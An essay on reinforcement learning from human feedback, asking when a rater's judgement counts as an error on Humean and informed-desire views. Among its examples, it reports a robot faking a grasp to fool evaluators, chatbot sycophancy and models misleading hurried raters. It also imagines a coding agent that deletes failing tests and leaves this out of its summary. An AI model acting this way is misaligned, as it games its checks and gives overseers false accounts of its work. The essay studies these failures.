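# Human feedback given on false beliefs and partial observation, and what a Humean view counts as error

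## How ratings train a model, and why their errors are hard to define

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains an AI model to produce behaviour that people's ratings or comparisons favour. Developers use it when they can recognise good behaviour but cannot write a formula for it, as with helpful conversation or backflips. People judge samples of the model's behaviour, and a separate reward model learns to predict those judgements. Training then pushes the AI model towards behaviour that the reward model scores highly.

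An evaluator is anyone whose judgement feeds into this process, such as a paid rater or a user who clicks a thumbs-up during a chat. Evaluators may judge based on a false belief, or under what researchers call partial observation, where they see only part of what the model did. Most people would say such a judgement can be wrong. It is harder to say what it is wrong about, especially for those who think things have value only because people desire them.

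### From comparisons to a trained model

The method took its modern form in 2017, when researchers at the AI companies OpenAI and DeepMind tried it on simulated robots and Atari video games. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward from its environment and adjusts itself to collect more. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues withheld that reward. Instead, an evaluator occasionally watched two clips of the program's behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picked the better one. The evaluator could also call the clips equally good. If the evaluator said the clips couldn't be compared, the researchers left that comparison out.

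The reward model, a neural network, gave a score to each moment of behaviour. The researchers used the comparisons to adjust it until the clips that people had preferred tended to have the higher total. A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm then changed the program's policy, its way of choosing actions, to maximise the predicted reward. The changed policy produced new clips to compare, and the cycle repeated.

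The reward model is needed because people have limited time to rate what a program does. *Learning from human preferences* (2017), OpenAI's announcement of the work, reports that a simulated robot learned to backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took an evaluator less than an hour. (OpenAI's staff also spent two hours writing a backflip reward by hand, and it produced a less elegant flip.) During training, the program accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience. The 900 pairs of two-second clips covered at most an hour of it, and the reward model scored the rest. This works well as long as the evaluator's choices are sound, but a mistaken choice affects a great deal of behaviour that nobody looks at.

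Developers later applied the scheme to language models. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) describes the process. Developers start with a model that can already follow a user's requests, collect people's preferences between its answers, and fit a reward model to those preferences. They then optimise the language model by sampling its answers and scoring them with the reward model. Raters often record how strongly they prefer one answer on a five- or eight-point scale, but training commonly uses only which answer they preferred. Lambert points out that the preferred answer is only better than the alternative shown, and sometimes both are wrong.

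Developers no longer rely on human ratings alone. In mathematics and code, a program can check the final answer or run tests, and developers train on the result directly. AI graders make many of the remaining judgements for less than a cent each, while Lambert puts the cost of a human comparison at a dollar or more. Still, he writes in the February 2026 edition of his book that these cheaper substitutes have not completely replaced human data, and Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for its Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 models lists "preference selection" among the tasks of its crowd workers. In the experiments of *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), models trained with a checker alone stayed poor at open-ended requests whatever prompts they practised on. With a preference reward model, the score on one test of chat quality rose from 34.3 when the prompts were all mathematics to 61.2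 when they were all chat. Yang, Fu and colleagues observe in *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026) that the criteria AI graders apply go back to preferences, annotations or rubrics that people supplied, so an error in human judgement can reach a model that no human rated.

### The choice rule

Getting from clicks to scores takes an assumption about how evaluators choose. The standard one, in the notation of Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, with the labels slightly shortened, is

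$$P(s \succ s') = \sigma(\beta(G - G')).$$

Here $s$ and $s'$ are two episodes, each a complete run of behaviour and its results, and $P(s \succ s')$ is the probability that the evaluator prefers $s$. The return $G$ is the total value of everything in $s$, measured by the evaluator's own desires, and $G'$ is the return of $s'$. The return is usually a sum of rewards, one for each step, and later steps may count for less. The function $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$ turns any number into a probability, which is one half when $x$ is zero and approaches one as $x$ grows. The positive number $\beta$ sets how closely choices follow value. When $\beta$ is near zero, the evaluator chooses almost at random, and when $\beta$ is very large, the evaluator almost always prefers the episode with the higher return.

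Suppose one episode is worth 3 to the evaluator and the other 2, and take $\beta = 1$. The evaluator then chooses the better episode with probability $\sigma(1)$, about 0.73. With $\beta = 3$, the probability would be about 0.95. Returns of 103 and 102 would give the same probabilities, because the formula depends only on the difference.

The calculation also works in reverse. If evaluators choose $s$ over $s'$ 73 times in 100, and $\beta$ is 1, the returns must differ by about 1, so the reward model fits the data best when its two scores differ by about 1. Lang and colleagues restate a more general 2023 result by Skalse and co-workers. Unlimited comparisons from an evaluator who sees everything and chooses by this rule determine the return of every episode, up to a constant added to all of them. This constant doesn't affect which behaviour is best. Under these ideal conditions, a developer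 could therefore recover what an evaluator values from their choices alone.

The rule allows for a kind of error. In the example, the evaluator picks the worse episode 27 times in 100. With enough comparisons these slips do no damage, and their frequency shows the size of the gap between the episodes. Christiano and colleagues also fitted their reward model as if people answered at random 10% of the time, because raters make some mistakes however lopsided the comparison is. On that assumption, raters would get even the easiest comparison wrong one time in twenty.

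Neither allowance covers an evaluator who is wrong in the same direction every time. If everyone who watches a clip mistakes a failure for a success, their choices will be consistent, and a reward model that fits those choices well will give the failure a high score. Adding more raters would make the score more precise but would not correct the error.

### Three ratings that seem wrong

Something close to this happened in the 2017 work. OpenAI describes a robot that was supposed to grasp an object but instead placed its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. Depth is hard to judge from flat video, so the evaluators approved, and training reinforced the pose. OpenAI then drew thick white lines into the scene to help people judge distance. OpenAI's announcement uses the word "trick" for what the policy did to the evaluators, but the behavior can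 be explained without any plan to deceive, since the pose scored well. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, retell the episode as one of false belief, in which the evaluators thought that the simulated hand held a ball and approved of the grasp they believed had happened.

A rater can approve a persuasive wrong answer even when they can see all of it. Suppose a rater compares two replies to a legal question outside their expertise. One is fluent, confident and wrong, the other is correct but rather clumsy, and the rater picks the fluent one. Lang and Forré give the example of an attempted proof of a mathematical conjecture, where an evaluator may see every line and still lack the competence to tell whether the proof is correct. They also cite a 2024 experiment by Wen and colleagues in which language models misled people who were short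 of time or expertise into overrating answers and programs.

A user who believes that antibiotics will cure a cold might say so to a chatbot, see it warmly agree, and click thumbs-up. Antibiotics do not work against the viruses that cause colds. Products commonly collect clicks like this, and Lambert notes that developers train on such feedback in some applications and only use it to measure how well models are doing in others. Training on it risks sycophancy, a model's tendency to endorse what a user believes or wants to hear even when it is false or unwise. Lambert counts sycophancy among the biases that come from people themselves and that instructions to raters often fail to mention. The example is awkward because the user was not deceived about the model's behaviour, and liked that it agreed.

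### What a rating could depart from

Describing these cases requires the ordinary notions of belief and desire. A belief is a state of mind about how things are, and it is true or false. A desire is a wish for things to be a certain way, and it may be satisfied or frustrated. When someone's belief doesn't match the world, they ought to change the belief, but when the world doesn't match their desire, they will try to change the world if they can.

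A rating depends on both the evaluator's beliefs and their desires. Lang and Forré treat an episode as a list of features. For each feature, they multiply the extent to which it is present by how much the evaluator likes it, and the sum of these products is the return. The extent is a matter of fact and the liking is a matter of desire, but evaluators have to go by the features they believe are present. Suppose someone watching a robot hand values a grasped ball at 1 and cares about nothing else. If the camera angle makes them wrongly believe the ball is in the hand, they will rate the episode 1, although its actual return is 0. If they then learn about the camera angle, their rating will drop, but they will like grasped balls as much as before.

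Humean subjectivism is the view that what is valuable for a person depends on that person's desires, and that reason can criticise those desires only through the beliefs they rest on. It is named after David Hume, who allowed two grounds for such criticism, a false belief about what exists and a mistake about means. On this view, someone who wants above all to collect bottle tops, and has no relevant false beliefs, is making no mistake. The view suits RLHF well because RLHF treats the evaluator's own desires as the thing to be learned and makes no provision for a value that nobody holds.

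Researchers tend to discuss the failures of such training as cases of Goodhart's law. The economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once people use it for control, and the popular version is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) applies the idea to reward models, stating that too much optimisation against one eventually hinders "the true objective". *Lecture 9* of Lambert's course on the subject explains that optimising the proxy typically improves performance on the true objective at first and later worsens it.

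Part of this is easy to understand on any theory of value. A reward model is an imperfect copy of people's ratings, optimisation finds the places where the copy is wrong, and more comparisons in those places would help. But with the robot hand, the copy may have been good. The ratings themselves had diverged from something, and we can't tell from the law alone what that was. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues could treat the game's own score as the true objective and check the results against it. The backflip had no score, so people had to judge whether the robot had done what was wanted. In the driving game Enduro, OpenAI reports training a program to keep level with the other cars, although the game awards points for passing them. That is bad driving by the game's score, but it was a success because the people in charge wanted it.

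A Humean has to find the true objective among the evaluator's desires, and cannot define a bad rating as one that departs from what is good whether or not anybody wants it. This looks easy in the robot hand case, since the evaluator wanted the hand to hold the ball and it didn't. With the persuasive wrong answer, the rating is an error only if the rater wanted a correct answer, and not just a convincing one. The user with the cold wanted to hear that they were right, and the chatbot told them so. Their thumbs-up was a mistake only if they also wanted something the agreement didn't give them, and there is a reason to judge the rating by that desire instead of the one the chatbot satisfied.

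## The Humean view that a rating errs only through false belief or ill-chosen means

The Humean account of a bad rating goes back to a few paragraphs about what can be wrong with a desire, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of Hume's *Treatise of Human Nature* (1739–40). Hume argues there against the old idea that reason and passion (his word for desires and emotions alike) fight for control of a person. He first claims that reasoning alone never moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up an account because he wants to pay a debt, and without some such purpose the total wouldn't move him to act. Likewise, learning that one thing causes another makes no difference to someone who is indifferent to both. Hume infers that reasoning can't hold a desire back either, because only a contrary impulse could do that, and reasoning doesn't supply one.

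He then argues that a passion cannot conflict with the truth, because it isn't a copy of anything. A belief is a kind of copy of how things are, so it can fail to match them. Hume thinks being angry is simply being in a certain state, like being thirsty or more than five feet tall. The comparison with height is hard to accept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009) reports that most theories take a desire to be for some state of affairs, such as drinking a cup of tea soon, whereas a person's height isn't for anything. But Hume's conclusion doesn't depend on the comparison. If Nora wants tea and there isn't any, her desire is unsatisfied but not false.

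### Two ways for a passion to be unreasonable

Hume allows two senses in which a desire or emotion can be called unreasonable. It may rest on a belief in something that doesn't exist, as when someone fears a burglar who isn't there. Or a person may act on it in a way that won't achieve what they want, because they have misjudged causes and effects. Even then, he writes, "'tis not the passion, properly speaking, which is unreasonable, but the judgment." Where there is no such misjudgement, the passion is not contrary to reason. Hume's notorious example is someone who would rather see the whole world destroyed than have a finger scratched. He could not call that preference a mistake, though he could still call it wicked, since he thought people tell virtue from vice by feeling.

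Hume points to what happens when someone discovers the truth. He may long for a fruit because he thinks it delicious, but "whenever you convince me of my mistake, my longing ceases." He still likes delicious things, and he wanted this fruit only because he believed it was one of them. Similarly, if he is doing something only because he thinks it will get him what he wants, he becomes indifferent to it as soon as he learns that it won't.

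Hume returns to the fruit example in Book 3 of the *Treatise*, in the section *Moral Distinctions not deriv'd from Reason*. He describes two errors. He sees the fruit from a distance and wrongly takes it to be pleasant, and then he chooses a bad way of reaching it. He denies that any third kind of error can enter into reasoning about actions. He says that both errors are mistakes of fact and usually innocent, and that a person who makes one is "more to be lamented than blam'd".

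Knowing that the fault lies in the judgement tells a developer what to repair. The people who approved the robot's fake grasp had a perfectly good desire for the hand to hold the ball. OpenAI drew lines in the scene to correct their idea of where the hand was, and didn't need to change what they wanted. The raters had done nothing blameworthy either. Hume describes behaviour that misleads an observer by accident. Someone looks through a window, sees him with his neighbour's wife and supposes that she is his own. Hume grants that his conduct is a little like a lie, but says that he didn't act in order to create the false belief. The robot hand didn't act in order to create one either.

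Not every false belief makes a rating wrong. In his later *Dissertation on the Passions*, Hume says that facts which excite neither desire nor aversion are no motive to action, "whether known or unknown, whether mistaken or rightly apprehended." An evaluator who cares only whether the hand holds the ball might wrongly think that a clip comes from an early stage of training, but that mistake would not change the rating.

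On what philosophers now call the Humean theory of reasons, someone has a reason to do something only if doing it would serve some desire they have. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reasons for Action* (2008) notes that whether Hume held such a view is controversial. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Hume's Moral Philosophy*, some interpreters think that for Hume reason requires people to take the known means to their ends, while others think he denied that reason places any requirements on action. Hume never says which view he holds. Suppose a rater wants above all to pick the correct answer, knows that this takes careful reading, and skims anyway. The rater is being unreasonable on the first interpretation but not on the second. Either way, the rater has no false belief, so an account of error limited to false beliefs would not cover this case.

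### Gin and petrol

The best-known modern example is from *Internal and external reasons* (1979), by the English philosopher Bernard Williams. A man wants a gin and tonic. He believes the bottle in front of him contains gin, but it contains petrol. Williams asks whether the man has a reason to mix the stuff with tonic and drink it.

Williams concludes that the man only thinks he has a reason to drink the petrol, although he is acting rationally relative to his false belief. It would be very odd to say that he has a reason to drink petrol. Williams sees some case for saying it, because if the man does drink, his desire and his belief explain why, and the explanation has the same form as it would if the bottle had held gin. He rejects this view because he thinks a theory of reasons has to deal with people's rationality as well as explain what they do.

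Williams's rule covers two descriptions of what the man wants. He wants to drink what is in this bottle, but only because of his false belief. He also wants to drink gin. Nothing is wrong with that desire, but he mistakenly thinks drinking from this bottle will satisfy it.

The standard terms for this are intrinsic and derived desire. An intrinsic desire is for something for its own sake, while a derived desire is for something a person believes will lead to, or be a case of, something else they want. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of wanting not to yell at a drunken reveller outside the window, either to avoid having rocks thrown at the window or because keeping quiet is itself a way of being civil. According to the entry, someone who wants one thing and comes to believe that another would help bring it about will, at least if they are rational, start to want the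 other thing too. The new desire is stronger the more they want the original thing and the more useful the other seems.

The evaluator's wish to reward a particular clip is like the man's wish to drink from a particular bottle, because it depends on a belief that the clip shows something the evaluator wants. If that belief is false and concerns what the model did or how things are, the rating is a factual error. The robot hand led evaluators to make errors of this kind. A rating is an instrumental error if it rests on a false belief about what will bring about something the evaluator wants. A manager makes this error if she knows exactly what a chatbot wrote but rates its flattery highly because she thinks it will make her staff work better, when it actually makes them careless.

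Some desires are of both kinds. A father may want his child to do well for the child's own sake and also because he would otherwise lose sleep. If he learned that he would sleep soundly regardless, he would lose the second reason but still want the child to do well. Correcting a belief can therefore weaken a desire without ending it, in which case the rating may or may not change.

### When the evaluator has a gap and not a falsehood

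An evaluator with a partial view may have no false belief, and Hume has little to offer on this case. In Book 3 he says he would deserve pity if he were mistaken about what will please him or didn't know the proper means of satisfying his desires. But his account of unreasonable passions requires a false judgement, and a person who has never considered a question hasn't made a false judgement about it.

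Williams goes further and thinks a person can have a reason to act without knowing that they have it, if they are ignorant of a fact that would move them to act given what they already want. But he requires the fact to be "fairly close and immediate" in its relevance to what the person is doing. If it is more remote, we say only that they would have a reason if they knew it. He doesn't try to say exactly where the line falls, but suggests that it is closely connected with whether the ignorance helps explain what the person actually does.

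Suppose a coding agent deletes two tests that its program kept failing, and a rater sees only the agent's final summary, which leaves this out. If the rater believes that the program passed every test, their approval is an ordinary factual error. If they never thought about the tests, they don't believe anything false about them, but they are missing a fact. The deletion bears directly on whether the work deserves approval, and the rater approved partly because they didn't know about it, so on Williams's view they had a reason to mark the work down. Suppose instead that the program will stop working in two years, when somebody changes a piece of software it relies on. The rater would care about that too, but it is too remote for most people to call the approval a mistake because of it.

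Some evaluators also know about the gap and allow for it. Suppose a rater has learned that agents who write a certain kind of summary have finished the job eight times in ten. The rater values a finished job at 1 and an unfinished one at 0, and is comparing such a summary with visibly half-finished work that they value at 0.5. The job with the summary is worth 0.8 on average, so the rater chooses it, but this time the agent has done nothing. The rater's belief that the job was 80% likely to be finished was calibrated, meaning that such jobs turn out finished about as often as the rater's confidence implies, so there was nothing false in it to correct. The rater would have chosen differently after seeing the agent's full record, but anyone who loses a sensible bet would also have chosen differently had they known the outcome.

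A rater can lose this calibration, though, because the 80% figure describes only the agents the rater has seen so far. If training changes the agents so that only 30% of those summaries come with a finished job, a rater who still expects 80% has a false belief, and the guess that used to be reasonable is now a factual error.

Williams therefore answers firmly about false beliefs but more vaguely about ignorance. The informed-desire view has no restriction to facts close at hand. Its standard is what people would want if they had all the relevant facts.

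### Whose end the click serves

Hume speaks of choosing means "insufficient for the design'd end", so to apply his view to a rating we need to know what the rating was for. A rating is an action, and the rater may want several things from it that have little to do with the answer on the screen.

A paid rater wants to be paid. Economists describe the relation between a company and its raters as one of principal and agent, in which one party hires another whose interests differ and whose effort it cannot observe. *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions* (2025) models the rater's utility as

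$$U = G_a(w) - E(\theta),$$

where $w$ is the payment, $G_a(w)$ is what the payment is worth to the rater, and $E(\theta)$ is the cost of the effort needed to work at quality $\theta$. (This $G_a$ has nothing to do with the return $G$ of an episode.) The quality of the AI's answers appears nowhere in the formula. A rater who matched it exactly would read carefully only as far as careful reading affected their pay.

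The company can try to give raters a reason to make an effort. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) considers comparing raters' judgements with an expert's, or testing whether each rater is self-consistent, and linking pay to the result. These checks address effort, but a sincere rater can still err through a false belief. Someone who always takes confident answers to be correct will be very consistent. Comparison with an expert would reveal the mistake, provided the expert doesn't share the belief.

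Getting checkers to make an effort may also become more expensive as models improve. *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* (2026) proves that if people who check an AI's work are paid according to how often the final output is correct, the payment needed to keep them trying grows without limit as the AI's error rate approaches zero. In a made-up example, a checker who makes an effort catches 80% of the errors, one who makes none catches nothing, and the effort costs the checker the equivalent of ten cents per answer. If the AI is wrong 20% of the time, effort raises the share of correct outputs from 80% to 96%, and a bonus of about 63 cents per correct output makes it worthwhile. If the AI is wrong 1% of the time, effort only raises the share from 99% to 99.8%, and the bonus has to be $12.50. With any smaller bonus, a checker who cares only about pay and ease would do better to approve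 everything without checking.

A chatbot user has other ends, which may be to cure a cold or to have a pleasant conversation. Their thumbs-up may not be a means to anything, since people often click it as they might smile at somebody. Hume's account still applies. He lists joy among the passions that can rest on a false supposition, and a user may be pleased with an answer because they believe it is true.

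The developer collects ratings in order to build a model that people find useful and will pay for. A rater might spend five seconds on a comparison and pick the longer answer, which happens to be wrong. The click earns the rater their money, but it doesn't help the developer learn which answer was better. If the developer takes the click for a considered judgement and trains on it, then the developer, not the rater, has a false belief and has chosen poor means.

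By Williams's argument, the developer can't truthfully tell a rater who cares only about pay, and got it, that there was a reason to read the answers properly. Williams discusses a Henry James story in which Owen Wingrave's family insist that he must join the army because his male ancestors were all soldiers. Owen hates everything about military life, and deliberating from what he cares about would never lead him to enlist. Williams thinks that if the family mean that Owen has a reason whatever his motivations, their claim is false or at best very unclear. People can still call someone like this selfish or inconsiderate, but Williams calls the suggestion that he is being irrational "bluff". Similarly, the developer may complain that the rater is idle, or unfair to colleagues who do the work properly, but can't truthfully say that the rater has made a mistake.

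Few people are quite like that. Williams counts loyalties, projects and commitments among a person's motivations, and these needn't be selfish. A rater who takes pride in the work, or who has promised to do it well and takes promises seriously, has a reason of their own to read both answers.

Under the standard choice rule, an evaluator's clicks depend on their values, but a hurried evaluator's clicks depend on something else. Random clicks would do little lasting damage, but people in a hurry seldom choose at random. If they always pick the longer answer, or the one on the left, the reward model will learn a consistent preference that nobody has.

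### Correcting the belief and keeping the desire

Hume's remark about the fruit suggests a test for any rating. The test is to replace the false beliefs behind the rating with true ones, keep the evaluator's intrinsic desires fixed, and let the derived desires adjust. The original rating was an error if and only if the evaluator would now rate differently.

The kind of sum that Lang and Forré use adds up how much the evaluator values each feature of an answer. Suppose a rater compares a fluent answer with a clumsy one and believes that both are correct, but the fluent one is wrong. The rater values correctness at 3 and fluency at 1, both for their own sake, so they score the fluent answer 4 and the clumsy one 3 and choose the fluent one. With the belief corrected, the fluent answer scores 1 and the clumsy one still scores 3. The rater would now choose the clumsy answer, so the original rating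 was an error. Another rater has the same false belief but values correctness at only 0.5. They prefer the fluent answer by 1.5 to 0.5, and with the belief corrected they still prefer it by 1 to 0.5, so their rating was not an error, even though it rested partly on a false belief.

We should hold fixed only the numbers that stand for intrinsic desires. Suppose a rater gives extra credit for footnotes only because they think an answer with footnotes is more likely to be true. If we treated the liking for footnotes as intrinsic and held it fixed, the test would pass a rating that the rater would disown once they knew the footnotes were invented.

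A preference that survives the correction of a false belief is good evidence of an intrinsic desire, but not proof of one. Hume writes as if a desire always stops once its basis is gone, whereas the account of derived desires in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy is explicitly about rational beings. Even after learning the truth, a rater may cling to a first impression or keep favouring footnotes out of habit.

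*RLHS* (2025) proposes a training method that comes fairly close to putting the correction test into practice. People usually rate an answer right after receiving it, so they go by the consequences they expect, and the answer itself may have shaped that expectation. In *RLHS*, an AI model simulates the consequences, and the evaluator sees them before rating the answer. A user might learn, for instance, that the shop the chatbot recommended doesn't stock the part they need. The paper argues mathematically that such hindsight generally reduces the gap between what training rewards and what benefits the user. Unlike the correction test, the method also supplies information where the user had no belief at all, and its corrections are only as good as the simulation.

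A 1995 essay by Williams helps explain why true beliefs should set the standard, and not the evaluator's actual beliefs. He restated his view as one about the conclusions that a person could reach "by a sound deliberative route" from their existing motivations. He held that a sound route involves correct facts but doesn't automatically involve prudence or morality. He treated facts differently because every rational deliberator has a general interest in being correctly informed.

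Sobel (2001), in *Explanation, Internalism, and Reasons for Action*, finds two faults with this. First, Williams demands an argument from anyone who says that rational people are necessarily committed to morality, yet gives none for saying that they necessarily want to be well informed. Second, even if they all did want this, it would show only that they have a reason to inform themselves, not that being informed is part of sound deliberation. If all rational people wanted to look at great art rather than poor imitations, it would not follow that they deliberate soundly only while looking at great art. Sobel doesn't deny that sound deliberation involves knowing the facts, but he thinks Williams hasn't shown why it does.

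These are good objections, but the correction test doesn't need the premise that Sobel attacks. The man with the bottle wants gin, and petrol won't satisfy that desire, however little he cares about being well informed in general. Similarly, someone who approves a broken program because they want one that works has a desire that the program fails to satisfy. In both cases, the standard for error comes from what the person wants. This reply is weaker where the evaluator was merely ignorant, because a frustrated desire shows only that the rating turned out badly, which can happen after a reasonable guess.

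A different worry is that this approach makes raters sound self-absorbed. A conscientious rater marks an answer down because it is false, without considering whether they desire truth. Queloz (2024), in *Internalism from the ethnographic stance*, answers this worry by reading Williams as explaining what makes it true that someone has a reason, not as giving people a rule to follow when they deliberate. He compares a person's motivations to their eyes, which they need to see but which don't appear in their field of view. So the rater can attend entirely to the answer, and the person applying the test has to ask what the rater cares about.

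### Six ratings

The table applies the test to six cases. Each verdict concerns the person who gave the rating, judged by that person's own ends.

| Rating | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A rater approves broken code, believing that it works | Factual error | The rater wants code that works, and would withdraw the approval on learning that this code doesn't |
| A rater makes a calibrated guess from a partial view, and the guess turns out wrong | No error | The rater's confidence was justified, so there is a gap to fill but no false belief to correct |
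| A rater prefers the longer answer, taking length as a sign of quality | Instrumental error, if length is a poor guide to quality in these answers | The rater picks long answers as a means of picking good ones, and would stop on learning that it doesn't work |
| A user rewards agreement because they enjoy it for its own sake | No error | The user would enjoy the agreement just as much after learning that their opinion is false |
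| A user with a false opinion rewards agreement as evidence of being right | Factual error | The user wants to be right, and would no longer value the agreement on learning that they are wrong |
| A rater clicks quickly for pay | No error | The click earns the money, and the rater wanted nothing else from it |

On the Humean view, whether a rater errs by using length as a sign of quality depends on how reliable that sign is. If longer answers are better nine times in ten, a rater who relies on length and knows its limits is making a calibrated guess, and the tenth case is bad luck. A rater who likes long answers for their own sake makes no error at all, even though all of these raters would choose the same answer.

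The quick clicker can also make a mistake, though only about how to earn money. Companies sometimes include questions whose answers they already know, the "golden questions" of the 2025 paper's title. A rater who rushes because they wrongly believe that nobody checks, and then loses the job, has chosen a bad means to their own end. This is an instrumental error even if every answer they picked was the better one.

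The two users who reward agreement are harder to tell apart in practice, because most people who like to hear that they are right also want to be right. When someone has both desires, whether their rating was an error depends on which desire is stronger. For example, a user who believes that antibiotics will cure a cold might give a thumbs-up to a chatbot that agrees. They may still enjoy the agreement after learning the truth, but if they care more about getting well, they will prefer an answer that corrects them, and their thumbs-up was an error. If they care more about the enjoyment, it was not an error.

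A user of the latter sort is possible, but we should be slow to assume that we have met one. Williams considers a person who needs medicine but persistently denies any interest in their own health. He accepts that they have no reason to take the medicine if they really lack this interest, the lack isn't due to a false belief, and they couldn't come to have the interest by deliberating from anything else they care about. He adds that we are seldom likely to think we know all this about anyone. When we insist that such a person has a reason, we usually suspect that at some level they want to be well. It is reasonable to suspect the same of someone who has just asked a chatbot how to treat a cold.

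## The informed-desire view that a rating errs when fuller information would change it

The correction test replaces an evaluator's false beliefs but does not fill gaps in their knowledge. Many philosophers who agree with Hume that a person's good depends on what they desire think we should fill the gaps too. They judge by informed desire, which is what a person would want, or would want for their actual self, if they had the relevant facts. By that standard, a rating is an error if the informed evaluator would rate differently, or would want their actual self to, even if the actual evaluator had no false beliefs.

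Sobel (2009), in *Subjectivism and Idealization*, describes a woman who desperately wants to marry her high-school sweetheart. She doesn't know that they are incompatible and that the marriage would be doomed. Sobel also supposes that he himself has no desire for pineapple but would love the taste if he tried it. In both cases, actual desires are a poor guide to what would benefit the person. The pineapple is the harder case for Hume, because it involves no mistaken desire to correct.

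Informed-desire theories are about what is good for the person who has the desires, while a rater often judges on someone else's behalf. But Sobel thinks the same account extends to reasons for action, and a rater's reasons can include a wish that a stranger get well. So we can ask what the rater would want the stranger to be told if the rater knew more.

### Three ways of informing an evaluator

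The American philosopher Richard Brandt, in *A Theory of the Good and the Right* (1979), proposed a test called cognitive psychotherapy, in which a person repeatedly brings the relevant facts to mind, as vividly as possible and at moments when they bear on the desire. The desire is rational if it would survive this process and irrational otherwise. Suppose a rater likes confident answers because the confident adults of her childhood were usually right. She may like them even though she knows that confidence is no guide to truth. If the liking would fade once she had dwelt on enough confident answers that were wrong, Brandt would discount the ratings that depended on it.

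Brandt saw that this could make far too many desires irrational. Almost any learned liking might weaken if a person kept reminding themselves how the thing they now like differs from whatever first gave them pleasure. His examples include a liking for Christmas carols and affection for one's mother. He therefore counted a desire as irrational only to the extent that this exercise would actually diminish it. Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I*, objects that there is no distinction between what would actually happen and what conceivably would, because both are equally hypothetical when nobody has carried out the exercise. This objection seems too quick, since a glass that would break if dropped is different from one that conceivably might, even if nobody drops either. However, hardly anyone has tried Brandt's exercise, so we don't know which of a rater's likings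 would survive it.

The economist John Harsanyi, in *Morality and the Theory of Rational Behavior* (1977), distinguished a person's manifest preferences from their true ones. Manifest preferences are the ones shown in behaviour, including any that come from false beliefs, careless thinking or strong emotion. True preferences are the ones the person would have if they knew all the relevant facts, reasoned with the greatest care and were in a state of mind suited to choosing well. A rater's clicks show manifest preferences. By Harsanyi's standard, a click is an error if the rater's true preferences would have led to a different one.

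Harsanyi's view settles the case of the rater who knowingly skims, which the correction test could not settle. If more care would have changed the rater's choice, Harsanyi can call the rating an error. The same goes for someone who rates while angry.

Railton (1986), in *Moral Realism*, imagines a traveller called Lonnie who feels ill in a foreign country and craves a glass of milk. Lonnie is dehydrated, which travellers often can't tell from how they feel, and milk would upset his stomach further. Railton then imagines Lonnie-Plus, who is Lonnie with complete and vivid knowledge of himself and his surroundings, and with no defect in his reasoning about means. Lonnie-Plus knows that clear fluids would help and how distasteful Lonnie would find them. All things considered, he would still want Lonnie to want them. Railton thinks a person's good is roughly "what he would want himself to seek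 if he knew what he were doing."

Lonnie-Plus acts as an adviser because what he wants for himself may be of no use to Lonnie. For instance, he already has all the information and so wants no more, but he may well want Lonnie to look for some. The same distinction applies to ratings. Suppose a heart patient later trains as a cardiologist. She may now prefer a terse reply full of abbreviations for her own use, but she would want her earlier self to get the plain one. A developer who asked only which reply the cardiologist preferred would wrongly conclude that the terse one was better for patients.

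Hume could accept much of this. Lonnie wants his stomach to settle, and milk is a bad means to that end. If he also craves the taste of home for its own sake but wants to recover more, the correction test gives the same result as Railton's view. The results can differ if Lonnie wants the milk more than he wants to recover. The test would then leave his choice of milk uncorrected, whereas Lonnie-Plus, with a vivid idea of what further dehydration would be like, might want Lonnie to give it up.

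Railton adds that Lonnie could come to want the right drink without hearing about dehydration. He drinks the milk and feels worse, then notices a sign for 7-Up and drinks several bottles because the taste is familiar. By morning he feels much better, and after a few such trips he comes to like clear drinks when he is ill. A chatbot's users might likewise learn from disappointment to stop rewarding some kinds of advice. But Railton warns that this sort of learning is unreliable, especially when a choice is only indirectly connected to its bad result. If poor medical advice takes ten years to cause harm, the user may keep rewarding it.

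### Further than Hume

The informed-desire view drops Williams's limit on remote facts. On this view, a rater who approves a program that will fail in two years has made an error if they would have rated it lower had they known.

This view also changes the verdict on the calibrated guess. An informed rater would not have approved the unfinished job, so the rating was an error, however well the rater had judged the odds. Holders of the view therefore have to distinguish a wrong rating from an unreasonable one. A rater can also be right by luck, as a second traveller described by Railton may be. The traveller, Tad, wants clear fluids and recovers. He may know the standard treatment, or he may just happen to fancy the right drink, and either way his wants match his interests.

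The view departs further from Hume when information changes what a person wants for its own sake. Suppose a user enjoys a chatbot's agreement, even though they know that it would have agreed just as warmly with the opposite opinion and that it is telling other people the reverse. Their thumbs-up is not an error under the correction test. But if they repeatedly called those other people to mind, their pleasure might well fade, and Brandt would then discount the thumbs-up. The user would have learned nothing new and would only enjoy the agreement less. A Humean can reasonably ask why this later reaction should have authority over the earlier one.

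### Whether anyone could be fully informed

In a 1988 article on Brandt, the philosopher David Velleman objected that there is no single correct way to present a fact. A person can take in the same fact through a sentence, a picture or a diagram, and each may affect their desires differently. For example, a rater might approve a recommendation to operate after reading "nine in ten patients are alive a year after this operation" but reject it after reading "one in ten is dead within the year", even though both state the same fact.

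The fairly obvious remedy for the two sentences is to show the rater both and point out that they are equivalent. Photographs are harder to handle. A picture of the surgical wound will move people more than any sentence about it, and a picture of the patient back at work will move them the other way. Brandt's instruction to be as vivid as possible doesn't determine which pictures to use or how long to look at them. Repetition makes matters worse, because someone who has read a death rate fifty times may mind it less without understanding it any better. The best a defender can do is to call a rating an error only if it would change under every fair presentation, and admit that the view doesn't settle whether ratings that would change under only some are errors.

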